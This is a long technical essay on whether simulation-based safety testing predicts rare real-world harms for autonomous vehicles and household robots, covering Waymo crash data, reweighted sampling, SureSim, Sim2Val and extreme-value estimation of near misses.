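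UDV also compares an observed effect of lane-keeping systems, about 3%, with an older forecast of up to 4%. The match is almost meaningless because the 3% is a difference of three percentage points in the mix of crashes. Only 16 of the crashes involved cars with the system, so a single crash would have changed the difference by six points.

For pedestrians and cyclists, simulations have predicted a larger benefit than field evidence has shown so far. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated a prototype in reconstructed crashes of ten types and reported that its main algorithm avoided 22% to 85% of them, depending on the type, and made the rest less severe. UDV found no statistically significant reduction in the severity of real crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. However, the insurers' database contains only serious cases, and most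 of the cars in it had older and simpler systems than the prototype.

### Waymo: simulated contacts and real crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published simulated crashes of two kinds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained person ready to take over. When the person took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. The researchers counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, including 29 that happened only in simulation and 18 that really happened.

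More than half of the contacts cannot be checked one by one, because the takeover prevented the outcome that the simulation was meant to predict. Each also depends on an assumption about how the other driver would have reacted. If the simulated drivers brake too readily, the contact count will be too low. Waymo could still have used the supervised miles to forecast the contact rate for cars with nobody at the wheel, then compared that forecast with the contacts those cars had.

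Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the crash. It avoided 32 of the 39 in which it replaced the other driver and reduced the severity of four more. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

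Like the re-runs of rear-end crashes, this method can count the crashes the software would prevent but not any new kinds it might cause, such as those from stopping for an obstacle that isn't there. Every case is one in which a human driver crashed, so a vehicle could avoid every crash in the sample and still be more dangerous than a person.

Crash counts from public roads include both effects. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main studies.

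| Driverless miles | Measure | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% lower |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower |

Waymo's insurance claim rates were still 86% and 90% lower than those of human drivers in the newest cars, a fairer comparison because many of those cars have emergency braking. A later study of 56.7 million miles split the crashes into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That is at least compatible with the simulated fatal crashes, where the software avoided or made less severe every crash except those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

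These studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers and give strong evidence that the cars crash less often. They don't compare the cars' crash rate with the company's own simulations, so they don't show whether its simulator predicts that rate. Software and service areas also changed between the simulations and the later driving, so dividing one published rate by the other wouldn't give a meaningful correction factor.

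Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, but even that is a short distance for measuring the rarest harms. At Urtasun's rough estimate of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about two deaths over those miles and have a 14% chance of causing none. So 200 million miles without a death would not yet show that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

### Sampling dangerous traffic and reweighting the result

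Testers can reach rare crashes sooner by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting the results for the increase. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues did this with a real automated car on test tracks. The surrounding traffic was virtual, as in the mixed-reality tests of small cars.

The researchers began with a model of ordinary traffic built from recordings of human driving. It gives the probability that a nearby driver will, for example, cut in or brake hard at a given moment. They then trained the virtual drivers to choose dangerous manoeuvres more often than those probabilities imply. Most moments on a road involve no danger, and the virtual drivers learn nothing from them, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data, which is what "dense" refers to.

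Counting the crashes directly would make the car look far too dangerous. Each crash therefore gets a weight,

w = p / q,

where p is the probability of the traffic's behaviour under the ordinary model and q is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes divided by the number of test drives.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 200,000 drives. The testers arrange a cut-in on half of 2,000 test drives and see 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so

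estimated crash rate = 50 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000005,

or one in 200,000, as it should be. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary traffic would have taken about 10 million drives, 5,000 times as many. Feng and colleagues report that their method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The estimate can only be as accurate as p. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model predicts, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more tests would not reveal the error because every test uses the same wrong p. Errors also multiply when a crash needs two independent manoeuvres in a row. The crash's weight is then the product of two ratios, so a model that makes each manoeuvre 50% too likely overstates the weight by a factor of 2.25.

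The problem is worse when testers don't think to make a danger more common in the test. Say a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one real drive in 1,000, and the car hits them 1% of the time. That causes twice as many crashes as the cut-ins do. If the test includes such a pedestrian on only one drive in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 drives will include none. The estimate would most likely stay at one in 200,000 with a narrow error range, although the true rate is three in 200,000. If the traffic model contains no such pedestrians, the method assigns them a probability of zero.

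Using a real car removes some sources of error, such as inaccurate simulation of its brakes or tyres. But like other mixed-reality tests, this one can't include a crash caused by a real sensor failing to detect another vehicle. The result is best read as the car's crash rate in the modelled traffic. It equals the rate on real roads only if the model accurately reproduces the behaviour that leads to crashes. Human drivers rarely crash, so recordings of them contain little of that behaviour.

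### Waabi's realism score

Urtasun founded Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and her figures on its simulator are the company's own claim. Waabi records a real drive and rebuilds it as a digital copy, including the road, the weather and the other vehicles. The same driving software then drives through the copy for some tens of seconds, with simulated sensor data and with other vehicles that react to it. The score compares the two paths:

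realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100.

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. Urtasun shows five examples, all lane changes or merges, that score between 99.0% and 99.8%. She doesn't say how many pairs of drives the company tested.

The pairing is a strength because comparing the real and simulated versions of the same scene exposes errors that totals can hide. Urtasun points out that a simulator can match the overall number of hard brakes and still be wrong about every one, if the real truck brakes for scraps of tyre and the simulated truck brakes for pedestrians who aren't there.

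But agreement between paths is weak evidence about crash frequency. The post doesn't define what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a 0.3% error for a truck that drives for 20 seconds at 90 km/h, covering 500 metres, is 1.5 metres. That could decide whether the truck touches a car in the next lane, though it wouldn't matter on an empty motorway. An average also hides rare failures. If one drive in 1,000 ended in a real crash that the simulator missed, and that pair of real and simulated drives scored zero, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point.

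The score also doesn't measure how often each scene occurs, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. It may well be good evidence for ordinary manoeuvres, but none of her examples involves a crash.

### What carries over to household and factory robots

Reweighting would work for a kitchen robot in the same way as for a car. A tester could put a glass at the edge of the counter in every second trial, count how often the robot knocks it off, and scale the result down to match how often glasses stand there in kitchens where robots work. Nobody has recorded that frequency, whereas Feng and colleagues could estimate the equivalent for roads from recordings of ordinary drivers.

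Testing with virtual obstacles transfers less well from cars to household robots. A car has to avoid touching other vehicles, so a test can end at contact and the physics of the crash doesn't matter. A household robot has to handle fragile things, and a virtual glass can't slip from a real gripper, so tests of drops and breakages need either real glasses or a simulator that models contact accurately. The method is much better suited to factory robots that must keep clear of people.

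The emergency-braking studies depended on records kept for other reasons. Drivers file insurance claims, the police write reports, and insurers know how many cars of each model are on the road and for how long. There is no comparable record when a robot breaks a plate. Calculating a robot accident rate would also require a count of the tasks during which accidents could have happened, covering the same robots as the accident records. Even for cars, the two counts can easily cover different vehicles or places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but notes that the mileage comes only from California while the incidents come from several places and include near misses.

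Exposure could grow quickly once robots are in homes. A thousand robots doing 20 tasks a day would complete 7.3 million tasks in a year, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would happen about 730 times. That would be enough to check a simulated violation rate quite precisely, if the robots or their owners recorded both the harms and the uneventful tasks.

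## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones: SureSim and Sim2Val

Until robots in homes produce accident records, testers can measure a simulator's error on a small number of paired trials and correct for it. They run a policy in many simulated scenes, repeat a random few of those scenes on the real robot, and compute

estimated real rate = simulated rate over all scenes + (real rate − simulated rate) over the pairs.

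Suppose a simulated robot commits a violation in 2% of 10,000 scenes. In 200 of those scenes, chosen at random, the real robot commits 12 violations (6%) and the simulated one commits 6 (3%). The estimated real-world violation rate is 2% + (6% − 3%) = 5%. The real trials alone would give 6%, but the simulated robot did worse in the 200 scenes than in the full set, which suggests that those scenes were harder than average, so the formula lowers the estimate.

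The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated random draws, however bad the simulator is. Write Y for the real outcome of a scene (1 for a violation, 0 for none) and f for the simulated one. On average, the formula gives

mean of f + (mean of Y − mean of f) = mean of Y.

A simulator that gave a random result for each scene would also pass this test, though it would make the estimate noisier. In Peng and colleagues' altered Clutter scenes, for example, the simulated robot had no violations and the real one had 53 in 90 rollouts. The formula gives 0% + 59% = 59%, the same rate as the real trials alone.

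The two means of f cancel only if the paired scenes and the simulated scenes come from the same population, and the result applies to real kitchens only if that population resembles them. Testers who mostly repeat, on the real robot, scenes that failed in simulation would have to reweight their results first.

### SureSim: a fifth to a quarter fewer real trials

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a small set of true answers to correct a model's predictions. To estimate how well policies trained on a few objects handle about 120 others, mostly toy kitchen items, they made a 3D model of each from a single image.

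One policy was trained to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects to put things in a box. Each real rollout was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit such as 0.25 when the object slipped out of the grasp. For the tomato policy, an object's real score was the average over five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 real rollouts. The object's simulated score was the average of 100 runs from slightly shifted positions.

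With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulated objects, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the tomato policy's average score from 0.187 to 0.160. It used over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed to reach that width without simulation. For π0, it used over 20% fewer.

The third test is the most like measuring a rare harm, and in it no SureSim variant gave a narrower interval than real trials alone. The test restricted π0 to three starting positions where it did well. Its real score averaged 0.983, equivalent to about one complete failure in 60 trials. Its simulated score averaged 0.932, and the correlation between paired scores was about -0.05. The real-minus-simulated differences had a variance of 0.029, twice the 0.014 of the real scores, so the simulator's average error was harder to estimate than the real average score.

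Badithela and colleagues recommend checking that the differences vary less than the real scores before running simulations on a large scale. This is sensible, but one failure in 60 trials gives a poor estimate of either variance.

Their study also shows how hard it is to draw both sets of scenes from the same population. The additional simulated objects came from an existing library of 3D models. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The gap may be chance, but if the library objects are harder to grasp, the formula lowers the estimated real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. An error of five points is tolerable when estimating a success rate, but too large for estimating a violation rate of 1%.

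*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) later adopted the same paired correction for fine manipulation tasks. For any task, the number of real trials this correction can save depends on how closely the paired outcomes agree.

### The largest possible saving

SureSim gives the simulated results full weight. A more flexible version uses them as a control variate, a quantity that varies along with the one of interest and whose average is cheap to measure:

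estimate = real rate on the pairs − b × (simulated rate on the pairs − simulated rate on all scenes).

Setting b = 1 gives the first formula, and b = 0 ignores the simulator. With n pairs and unlimited simulated scenes, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, f) + b² Var(f)] / n.

This is smallest when b = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f), which gives

smallest variance = (1 − r²) × Var(Y) / n,

where r is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same scene. Real trials alone have a variance of Var(Y) / n, so simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The number of real trials needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor, and the largest possible saving is r². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials, 0.7 saves about half and 0.9 saves 81%.

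*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) explains that for yes-or-no outcomes, no other estimator that is unbiased in large samples can save more real trials using the same predictions. Changing the formula therefore won't make up for a weak simulator, and testers would need simulated results that better predict which real trials end in harm.

### Sim2Val: large savings on averages, none measured on rare harms

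In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates on a car and a four-legged robot. For the car, they took recorded drives through intersections and along curvy roads, and rebuilt them in a simulator that learns its scenes from camera recordings. Each simulated run replayed two seconds of the drive and then let the driving policy continue for eight. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane's centre.

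The table compares the Sim2Val and SureSim results with the theoretical limit. Cutting variance by 25% is equivalent to needing 25% fewer real trials for the same precision.

| Test | Correlation between paired outcomes | Largest possible saving | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SureSim, tomato policy | 0.70 | 49% | over 25% |
| SureSim, π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | over 20% |
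| SureSim, π0, three easier positions | -0.05 | 0.3% | none |
| Sim2Val, car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 99% | 83% |
| Sim2Val, four-legged robot, speed error | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

SureSim falls short of the limit at least partly because its intervals are guaranteed to be valid for small samples, which makes them wider. The car result also falls short, because the researchers had only 781 additional simulated runs. Even so, 138 pairs gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have. The variance of the other three driving averages fell by 70% to 82%.

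These reductions are impressive, but the correlation is probably so high because each simulated run starts from the recorded traffic and lasts only eight seconds. The starting layout therefore largely determines how close the nearest vehicle will be. Like Waabi's realism score, an average distance hides rare crashes.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues measured how far its speed differed from the commanded speed over two seconds, in 200 paired trials. Simulated and real errors were almost unrelated. They then used 40 of the pairs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This reduced the variance by 6%. They write that matching this without simulation would require 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training, because reducing the variance by 6% is equivalent to adding about 13 tests to the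 original 200.

Neither study estimated the rate of a real safety violation. The closest Luo and colleagues came was comparing two kinds of driving simulation, one in which other cars follow fixed paths and a more computationally demanding one in which they react. The two had a correlation of about 0.43 on whether the car came within a second of a collision at an intersection, which limits the saving to 18%. Two simulations of the same scenes should agree more closely than a simulation and real driving, so this result is discouraging for near misses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on averages may not capture safety-critical concerns.

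*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that doesn't need paired trials. The method trains a network on simulations and older tests to predict the real result from the starting scene, then corrects the predictions with real trials held out of training. On driving tasks where one simulator stood in for real roads, it cut the variance by up to 38.4%. It also worked for a real arm that stacked cubes, using 5,000 simulated rollouts, 100 real ones and 200 photographs of starting positions. It too estimates averages, and the paper leaves rare, severe outcomes to future work.

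### A harm that occurs in 1% of trials

Suppose a robot breaks something in 1% of real trials and 1% of simulated ones, and half of the real breakages happen in scenes where the simulated robot also breaks something. In 10,000 paired scenes, the expected counts are:

| | Real breakage | No real breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated breakage | 50 | 50 |
| No simulated breakage | 50 | 9,850 |

The covariance is the share of scenes with both breakages minus the share expected by coincidence, or 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0049. Each side has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The correlation is therefore

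r = 0.0049 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.495,

and the saving is r² ≈ 0.245, or about a quarter. Measuring the 1% rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,520 real trials without the simulator and 1,150 with it.

This simulator is very good by the standards of the earlier experiments, because its overall rate is right and half of the breakages it simulates also happen in reality. The saving of a quarter assumes the best weight, b ≈ 0.495. At full weight, as in the first formula, the real-minus-simulated difference has a variance of 0.0100, slightly more than the 0.0099 of the real outcomes, so the simulator saves nothing.

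The example also gives a useful shortcut. When harms are rare on both sides, coincidental overlap is negligible, and the covariance is nearly equal to the share of scenes with harm in both. Dividing its square by the two variances gives

r² ≈ recall × precision,

which is 0.5 × 0.5 here. A simulator that catches every real harm but raises nine false alarms for each one would save only about 10%. The simulator in the rover study had a recall of 0.67 and a false-positive rate of 0.09. If both stayed the same for a failure that happens once in 1,000 scenes, the exact calculation gives a saving of 0.4%.

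Chen and colleagues found the same problem in medical images. They estimated the share of skin photographs that showed melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best classifier separated the two groups reasonably well, giving a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless spot 83% of the time. But it reduced the number of laboratory-confirmed diagnoses needed by only 3%, from 1,334 to 1,296. When they estimated the balance between two common cell types, a good classifier reduced the number needed from 785 to 306.

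### Why a correlation across policies can't be used here

The formula uses the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of individual trials by one policy. Correlations between policies' simulated and real success rates compare averages, so a value above 0.9 can't be put into the formula to claim savings above 80%.

The correlation across policies can be completely different from r, the correlation across scenes for a single policy. If five policies break a rule in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of trials, both in simulation and in reality, the correlation across policies is 1. But the scenes where a policy breaks the rule in simulation may be unrelated to those where it does so in reality. Then seeing the simulated robot hit a glass in one scene doesn't help predict whether the real one will, so r is zero and the simulator doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

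Even a perfect simulator can have a low trial-by-trial correlation with real outcomes if harm depends partly on luck. Suppose one scene in ten has a 10% risk of a drop and the rest have none, for an overall rate of 1%. If a simulator reproduces these risks exactly and runs each scene once, its correlation with the real outcomes is only 0.09, because simulated and real drops rarely happen in the same trial. Running each scene many times and averaging the results, as Badithela and colleagues did, shows which scenes are risky and raises the correlation to 0.30, but the saving is still only 9%.

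The testers can't avoid this apparent waste because they don't know that the simulator's own rate is exactly right. The correction works for bad simulators because it never assumes that a simulator is good.

### When no paired trial ends in harm

All these formulas require enough harms in the pairs to measure the simulator's error. If the real rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance that 60 pairs contain no real harm. Every Y is then zero, so the estimated covariance and the best weight b are also zero. The control-variate formula then gives a real rate of exactly 0% with zero variance, so its confidence interval has no width and excludes the true rate of 1%.

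Giving the simulated results full weight causes a less obvious error. Suppose 10,000 simulated scenes contain 20 harms, and the 60 paired trials contain none, real or simulated. The measured real-minus-simulated difference is zero in every pair, so the simulator appears perfectly accurate. The estimate is 0.2%, with a standard 95% interval from about 0.11% to 0.29%. But a robot with a real harm rate of 4.9% would have a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without harm. The narrow interval reflects only the large number of simulated scenes, and adding more would narrow it further without making it more accurate.

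Standard intervals can fail even on much easier data. Badithela and colleagues tested the control-variate intervals from Sim2Val on artificial data with 100 pairs and a known true average. At high correlations and lower confidence levels, the intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew with the amount of simulated data. The artificial scores were spread evenly around 0.5, so the intervals would probably be less reliable for rare harms.

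Correcting the variance estimate doesn't solve the problem either. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found that the intervals from a related method, which also chooses which cases to check, were sometimes too narrow when few cases were checked. They add a correction that widens the intervals, but they calculate it from the observed prediction errors, so it is zero when every prediction was "no harm" and no harm occurred.

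SureSim avoids false certainty by building its intervals with a method that is valid for any sample size, as long as the scores fall within a known range. But simulation can do little when the pairs contain no real harm. After 60 real trials without harm, a 95% guarantee that holds for any simulator must still allow for a real harm rate of up to about 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 real trials without harm, no matter how many simulated trials are added.

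## Experiments that could test whether rare harms transfer

The direct way to test rank transfer is to run two policies on hardware until it is clear which one causes harm more often, then check whether the simulator put them in the same order. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

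real trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two real harm rates. The last column below assumes two minutes per trial, including the time to put the objects back.

| Real harm rates | Real trials per policy | Robot time for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 13 hours |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,570 hours |

Robot researchers rarely run close to this many rollouts. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language-action models on real robots, reports that the usual sample is 10 to 20 rollouts. By its calculation, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of rollouts.

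Two policies aren't really enough either, because random guessing would order them correctly half the time. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so guessing would rank them all correctly only about 4% of the time.

Testing both policies on matched scenes reduces the number of trials needed if they tend to cause harm in the same scenes. The number of pairs required depends on how often their outcomes differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how researchers test them, gives a requirement of 57 matched pairs to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% would take about 1,570 pairs if half of the safer policy's harms happened in scenes where the other policy also caused harm, and about 780 if all of them did.

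Testers can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one such test that needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods, and *Beyond Binary Success* found that early stopping also reduces the number of trials when rollouts get graded scores. But the hardest simulated pass-or-fail comparisons in that paper involved gaps of ten percentage points, and cutting 2,300 trials by 32% would still leave more than 1,500.

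Frequency transfer is somewhat easier to test for a single policy, because the simulated rate can be measured without a physical robot. If a policy causes harm in 1% of simulated trials but has a real rate of 2%, about 1,200 real trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some methods reduce the number of real trials needed, but each adds an assumption. Carmakers have the same problem. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods proposed for reducing carmakers' test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

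### Sampling scenes that simulation calls risky and safe

One option is to run more of the real trials in scenes where the simulator predicts a high risk of harm. A team runs its policy in many simulated scenes, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in real kitchens, and flags the riskiest. It then runs real trials in separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged scenes.

| | Flagged scenes | Unflagged scenes |
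|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 5% | 95% |
| Real trials | 300 | 700 |
| Real harms | 30 | 1 |
| Real harm rate | 10% | 0.14% |

Counting 31 harms in 1,000 trials would overstate the danger, because flagged scenes make up 30% of the trials but only 5% of kitchens. Weighting each group by its real share gives

overall harm rate = 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.14% ≈ 0.64%.

This is a simple version of the reweighting that Feng and colleagues used for dangerous traffic. The standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, and matching it with randomly chosen scenes would take about 2,400 real trials.

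About 70% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged scenes, where the estimate rests on a single harm in 700 trials. The exact 95% interval for that harm rate runs from 0.004% to 0.79%. In the example, flagged scenes account for an estimated 79% of all real harm, which would be an impressive result for the simulator, but the uncertainty about unflagged scenes alone means the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 99%.

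Putting nearly all the real trials into flagged scenes is therefore a mistake, even though those scenes produce nearly all the harms. With 900 flagged trials and 100 unflagged ones, the standard error would be about 0.36 points, worse than the 0.25 points from 1,000 random trials. The 300/700 split is close to the best one for these rates.

The design tests whether the simulator's ranking of scenes by danger carries over to the real world. If it does, flagged scenes should be more dangerous than unflagged ones in real trials. The design also gives a real harm rate to compare with the simulated one. Sohail and colleagues sampled both flagged and unflagged cases in their rover experiment, but they found their noise patterns by searching for problems, so they could not reweight the results by how often each pattern ordinarily occurs.

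Simulation is fast enough to do the flagging. *ROBOGATE* (2026) ran 10,000 simulated trials across the possible conditions for each of two robot arms, then 10,000 more for one arm near the boundary between success and failure, all in under 14 hours on one computer. A safety test would need to find the boundary between harmless and harmful outcomes, which may lie elsewhere. The success rate for the arm tested twice rose from 33% to 64% only because the second stage used different conditions. Estimating its success rate in a real workplace would require knowing how common each condition is there.

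As with reweighted traffic, the result leaves out any danger, such as a mirror, that is missing from the list of scenes. The best protection is to compile the list from recordings of real kitchens before building the simulated ones.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that testing selected scenarios is not always more likely to find faults than testing ordinary ones. Suppose a self-driving car has one fault, which causes failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios and a share d of selected ones. The chance of missing the fault after t tests is (1 − q)^t with ordinary scenarios and (1 − d)^t with selected ones, so selection helps only if d is larger than q. If the scenarios are selected using a simulator that mispredicts which scenarios are dangerous, d could easily be smaller than q.

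### Measuring how close each rollout came to harm

Researchers could record a margin for every rollout, such as the smallest clearance, the largest contact force or how far an object slipped in the grip, instead of only counting harms. In a count, a gripper that misses a glass by two millimetres gets the same score as one that misses by 20 centimetres. Researchers could then estimate the chance of harm from the worst margins using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values.

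Traffic researchers already use near misses to estimate crash risk. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that near misses alone don't show how likely a crash is, so extreme-value methods extrapolate from the pattern of near misses to the point of collision. Researchers usually measure how close vehicles came to crashing by time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and path.

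*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) describes the two common methods. Block maxima divides the data into blocks, keeps the worst value in each and fits a curve called the generalized extreme value distribution. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with sensor data from Waymo's cars, treating each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block and keeping the pair's shortest time to collision. Peaks over threshold keeps every value beyond a chosen limit and fits a generalized Pareto distribution. In that distribution, the chance that a near miss goes at least a distance y beyond the limit is

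(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they get worse, and the shape ξ sets whether the distribution's tail is short or long. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a robot arm comes within 20 millimetres of a glass in 100 of 1,000 real rollouts, and the best fit to those 100 clearances has σ = 5 millimetres and ξ = 0. Contact means going the full 20 millimetres beyond the limit, so

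contact rate = 0.10 × e^(−20/5) ≈ 0.18%.

The 95% interval for the contact rate estimated from near misses is roughly 0.06% to 0.55%. Counting contacts directly would give about two in 1,000 rollouts, with an interval of 0.02% to 0.72%. Using the near misses therefore helps only about as much as running two-thirds more trials would. If near misses became rarer twice as fast, with σ = 2.5 millimetres, the estimated contact rate would be one in 30,000, with an interval spanning about four orders of magnitude.

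Continuous scores reduce the number of rollouts needed far more for comparing typical performance than for measuring rare harms. *PhAIL* predicts that comparing whole distributions of scores could separate its most closely matched policies with about 45 rollouts or fewer per test condition. But harm depends on the far end of the distribution, where even a large sample contains few rollouts.

The extrapolation also assumes that harms have the same causes as near misses and are only more severe. That is plausible for an arm that wanders a little from its planned path, since small deviations produce near misses and large ones produce contact. It fails for an arm whose camera doesn't detect clear glasses. Such an arm may keep well away from every glass it detects and hit the others, so its near misses would give no warning. Near misses can also overstate the risk, since a precise policy that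 always passes five millimetres from the glass has many of them and may never touch it.

Researchers can partly check the extrapolation in simulation by running enough rollouts to count contacts directly, then seeing whether extrapolating from the simulated near misses would have predicted that count. If it wouldn't have, there is little reason to trust the same extrapolation on hardware. If it would have, they can test frequency transfer without waiting for real accidents by comparing the fitted scale and shape in simulation with those on hardware.

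Measuring margins could also have helped explain why Peng and colleagues saw no simulated violations on Clutter. The largest tilt in each rollout would show whether the simulated cups often rocked almost to the 45-degree limit or barely moved, and the researchers could compare it with the same measurement on the real table.

### Making harm common, then letting it become rarer

Testers can also raise the harm rate on purpose. They might push glasses closer together, speed up the arm or coat a mug with oil, with a dummy in place of a person. They then ease the conditions in steps, checking at each one whether simulation and reality still agree. This tests whether a correction factor measured on common harms still works on rarer ones.

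This would expose the friction error described earlier, where the ratio of real to simulated drops rose from 3.6 to 8.9 as the real drop rate fell from 15.9% to 2.3%. Observing about 20 real drops at each rate would take roughly 1,000 real trials in total. With unlimited simulated trials, an experiment of that size would detect the change in the ratio about 85% of the time.

In a stricter version of the test, researchers would predict the result of each step from the steps before it and publish the prediction before running the robot.

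Each experiment should change only one condition at a time and keep the definition of harm fixed. Peng and colleagues built their altered simulated scenes this way, varying the target's appearance, its position, the background or the instruction while keeping the same safety rule. If the glasses move closer together and the lights also dim, nobody can tell which change made the simulator and the real robot disagree.

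The main danger is that harder conditions can change the cause of harm as well as make it more common. An oiled mug slips because of low friction, whereas most ordinary drops might come from a finger catching the rim. A simulator that models friction well but rims poorly would then match real results at every level of oil but not with a clean mug. Expendable objects cause a similar problem, because a plastic tumbler is lighter than a glass and topples differently. Cheap second-hand glasses are a better choice, though someone has to clean up the breakages. A dummy doesn't flinch or reach for the thing the robot is holding, so it is better for testing whether the robot notices a person than for testing how the two would interact.

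If agreement between simulation and reality holds at harm rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, it probably holds at 1%, but extending it to one in 10,000 assumes that no new cause of harm becomes the main one in between.

### Rebuilding real incidents without knowing the outcome

If robot logs already record real harms, researchers can pair each incident with an uneventful run of the same policy on a similar task. A modeller rebuilds every scene in simulation without knowing which runs ended in harm. The policy then runs many times in each rebuilt scene. If harms transfer, the policy should cause harm more often in the incident scenes than in the uneventful ones, and the harm should be the same kind as in the original incident.

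The number of incidents needed doesn't depend on how rare they are. If the simulated policy caused harm in half of the incident scenes and a tenth of the uneventful ones, about 25 scenes of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But at one harm per 1,000 tasks, collecting 25 incidents would take about 25,000 recorded tasks.

The outcome should be hidden from the modeller because rebuilding a scene takes a lot of judgement. The log may show where the glass stood but not its weight or how slippery the counter was. A modeller who knows that the glass fell can unintentionally choose values that make it fall, which reproduces the incident without showing that the simulator could have predicted it. The logs can also reveal the outcome, for example by stopping abruptly when something breaks, so they should all end at the same stage of the task.

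That stage should come before the robot first touches anything. If the rebuilt run started half a second before impact, with the glass already tipping, almost any simulator would predict the outcome correctly.

The choice of uneventful runs can also hide a cause. If researchers matched each accident in front of a television with an uneventful run in front of a television, they could learn why some of those runs went wrong, but not whether televisions make accidents more likely. The design tests mode transfer and, to some extent, rank transfer across scenes. It can't produce a harm rate without the total number of uneventful runs, because the researchers chose to make half of the scenes incidents.

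### Pooling failure logs across laboratories

A single laboratory is unlikely to record 25 rare incidents, but many together might. RoboColosseum, a project with the AI model and data hosting company Hugging Face, plans tests on that scale. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) reports Hugging Face's announcement on X that the project will provide more than 100 robots in 140 environments and 10,000 hours of testing. The robots range from small robotic arms to humanoids, and the partners intend to publish every rollout, including failures.

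At three minutes per rollout, 10,000 hours would produce 200,000 rollouts. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would happen about 200 times, and one that occurs once in 10,000 about 20 times. No published comparison of simulated and real robot harm is nearly that large.

If 20 policies shared the time equally, however, each would get only 10,000 rollouts. That is plenty to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%, but less than half the number needed to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. At a rate of 0.1%, each environment would average between one and two harms, too few to show which environments are dangerous.

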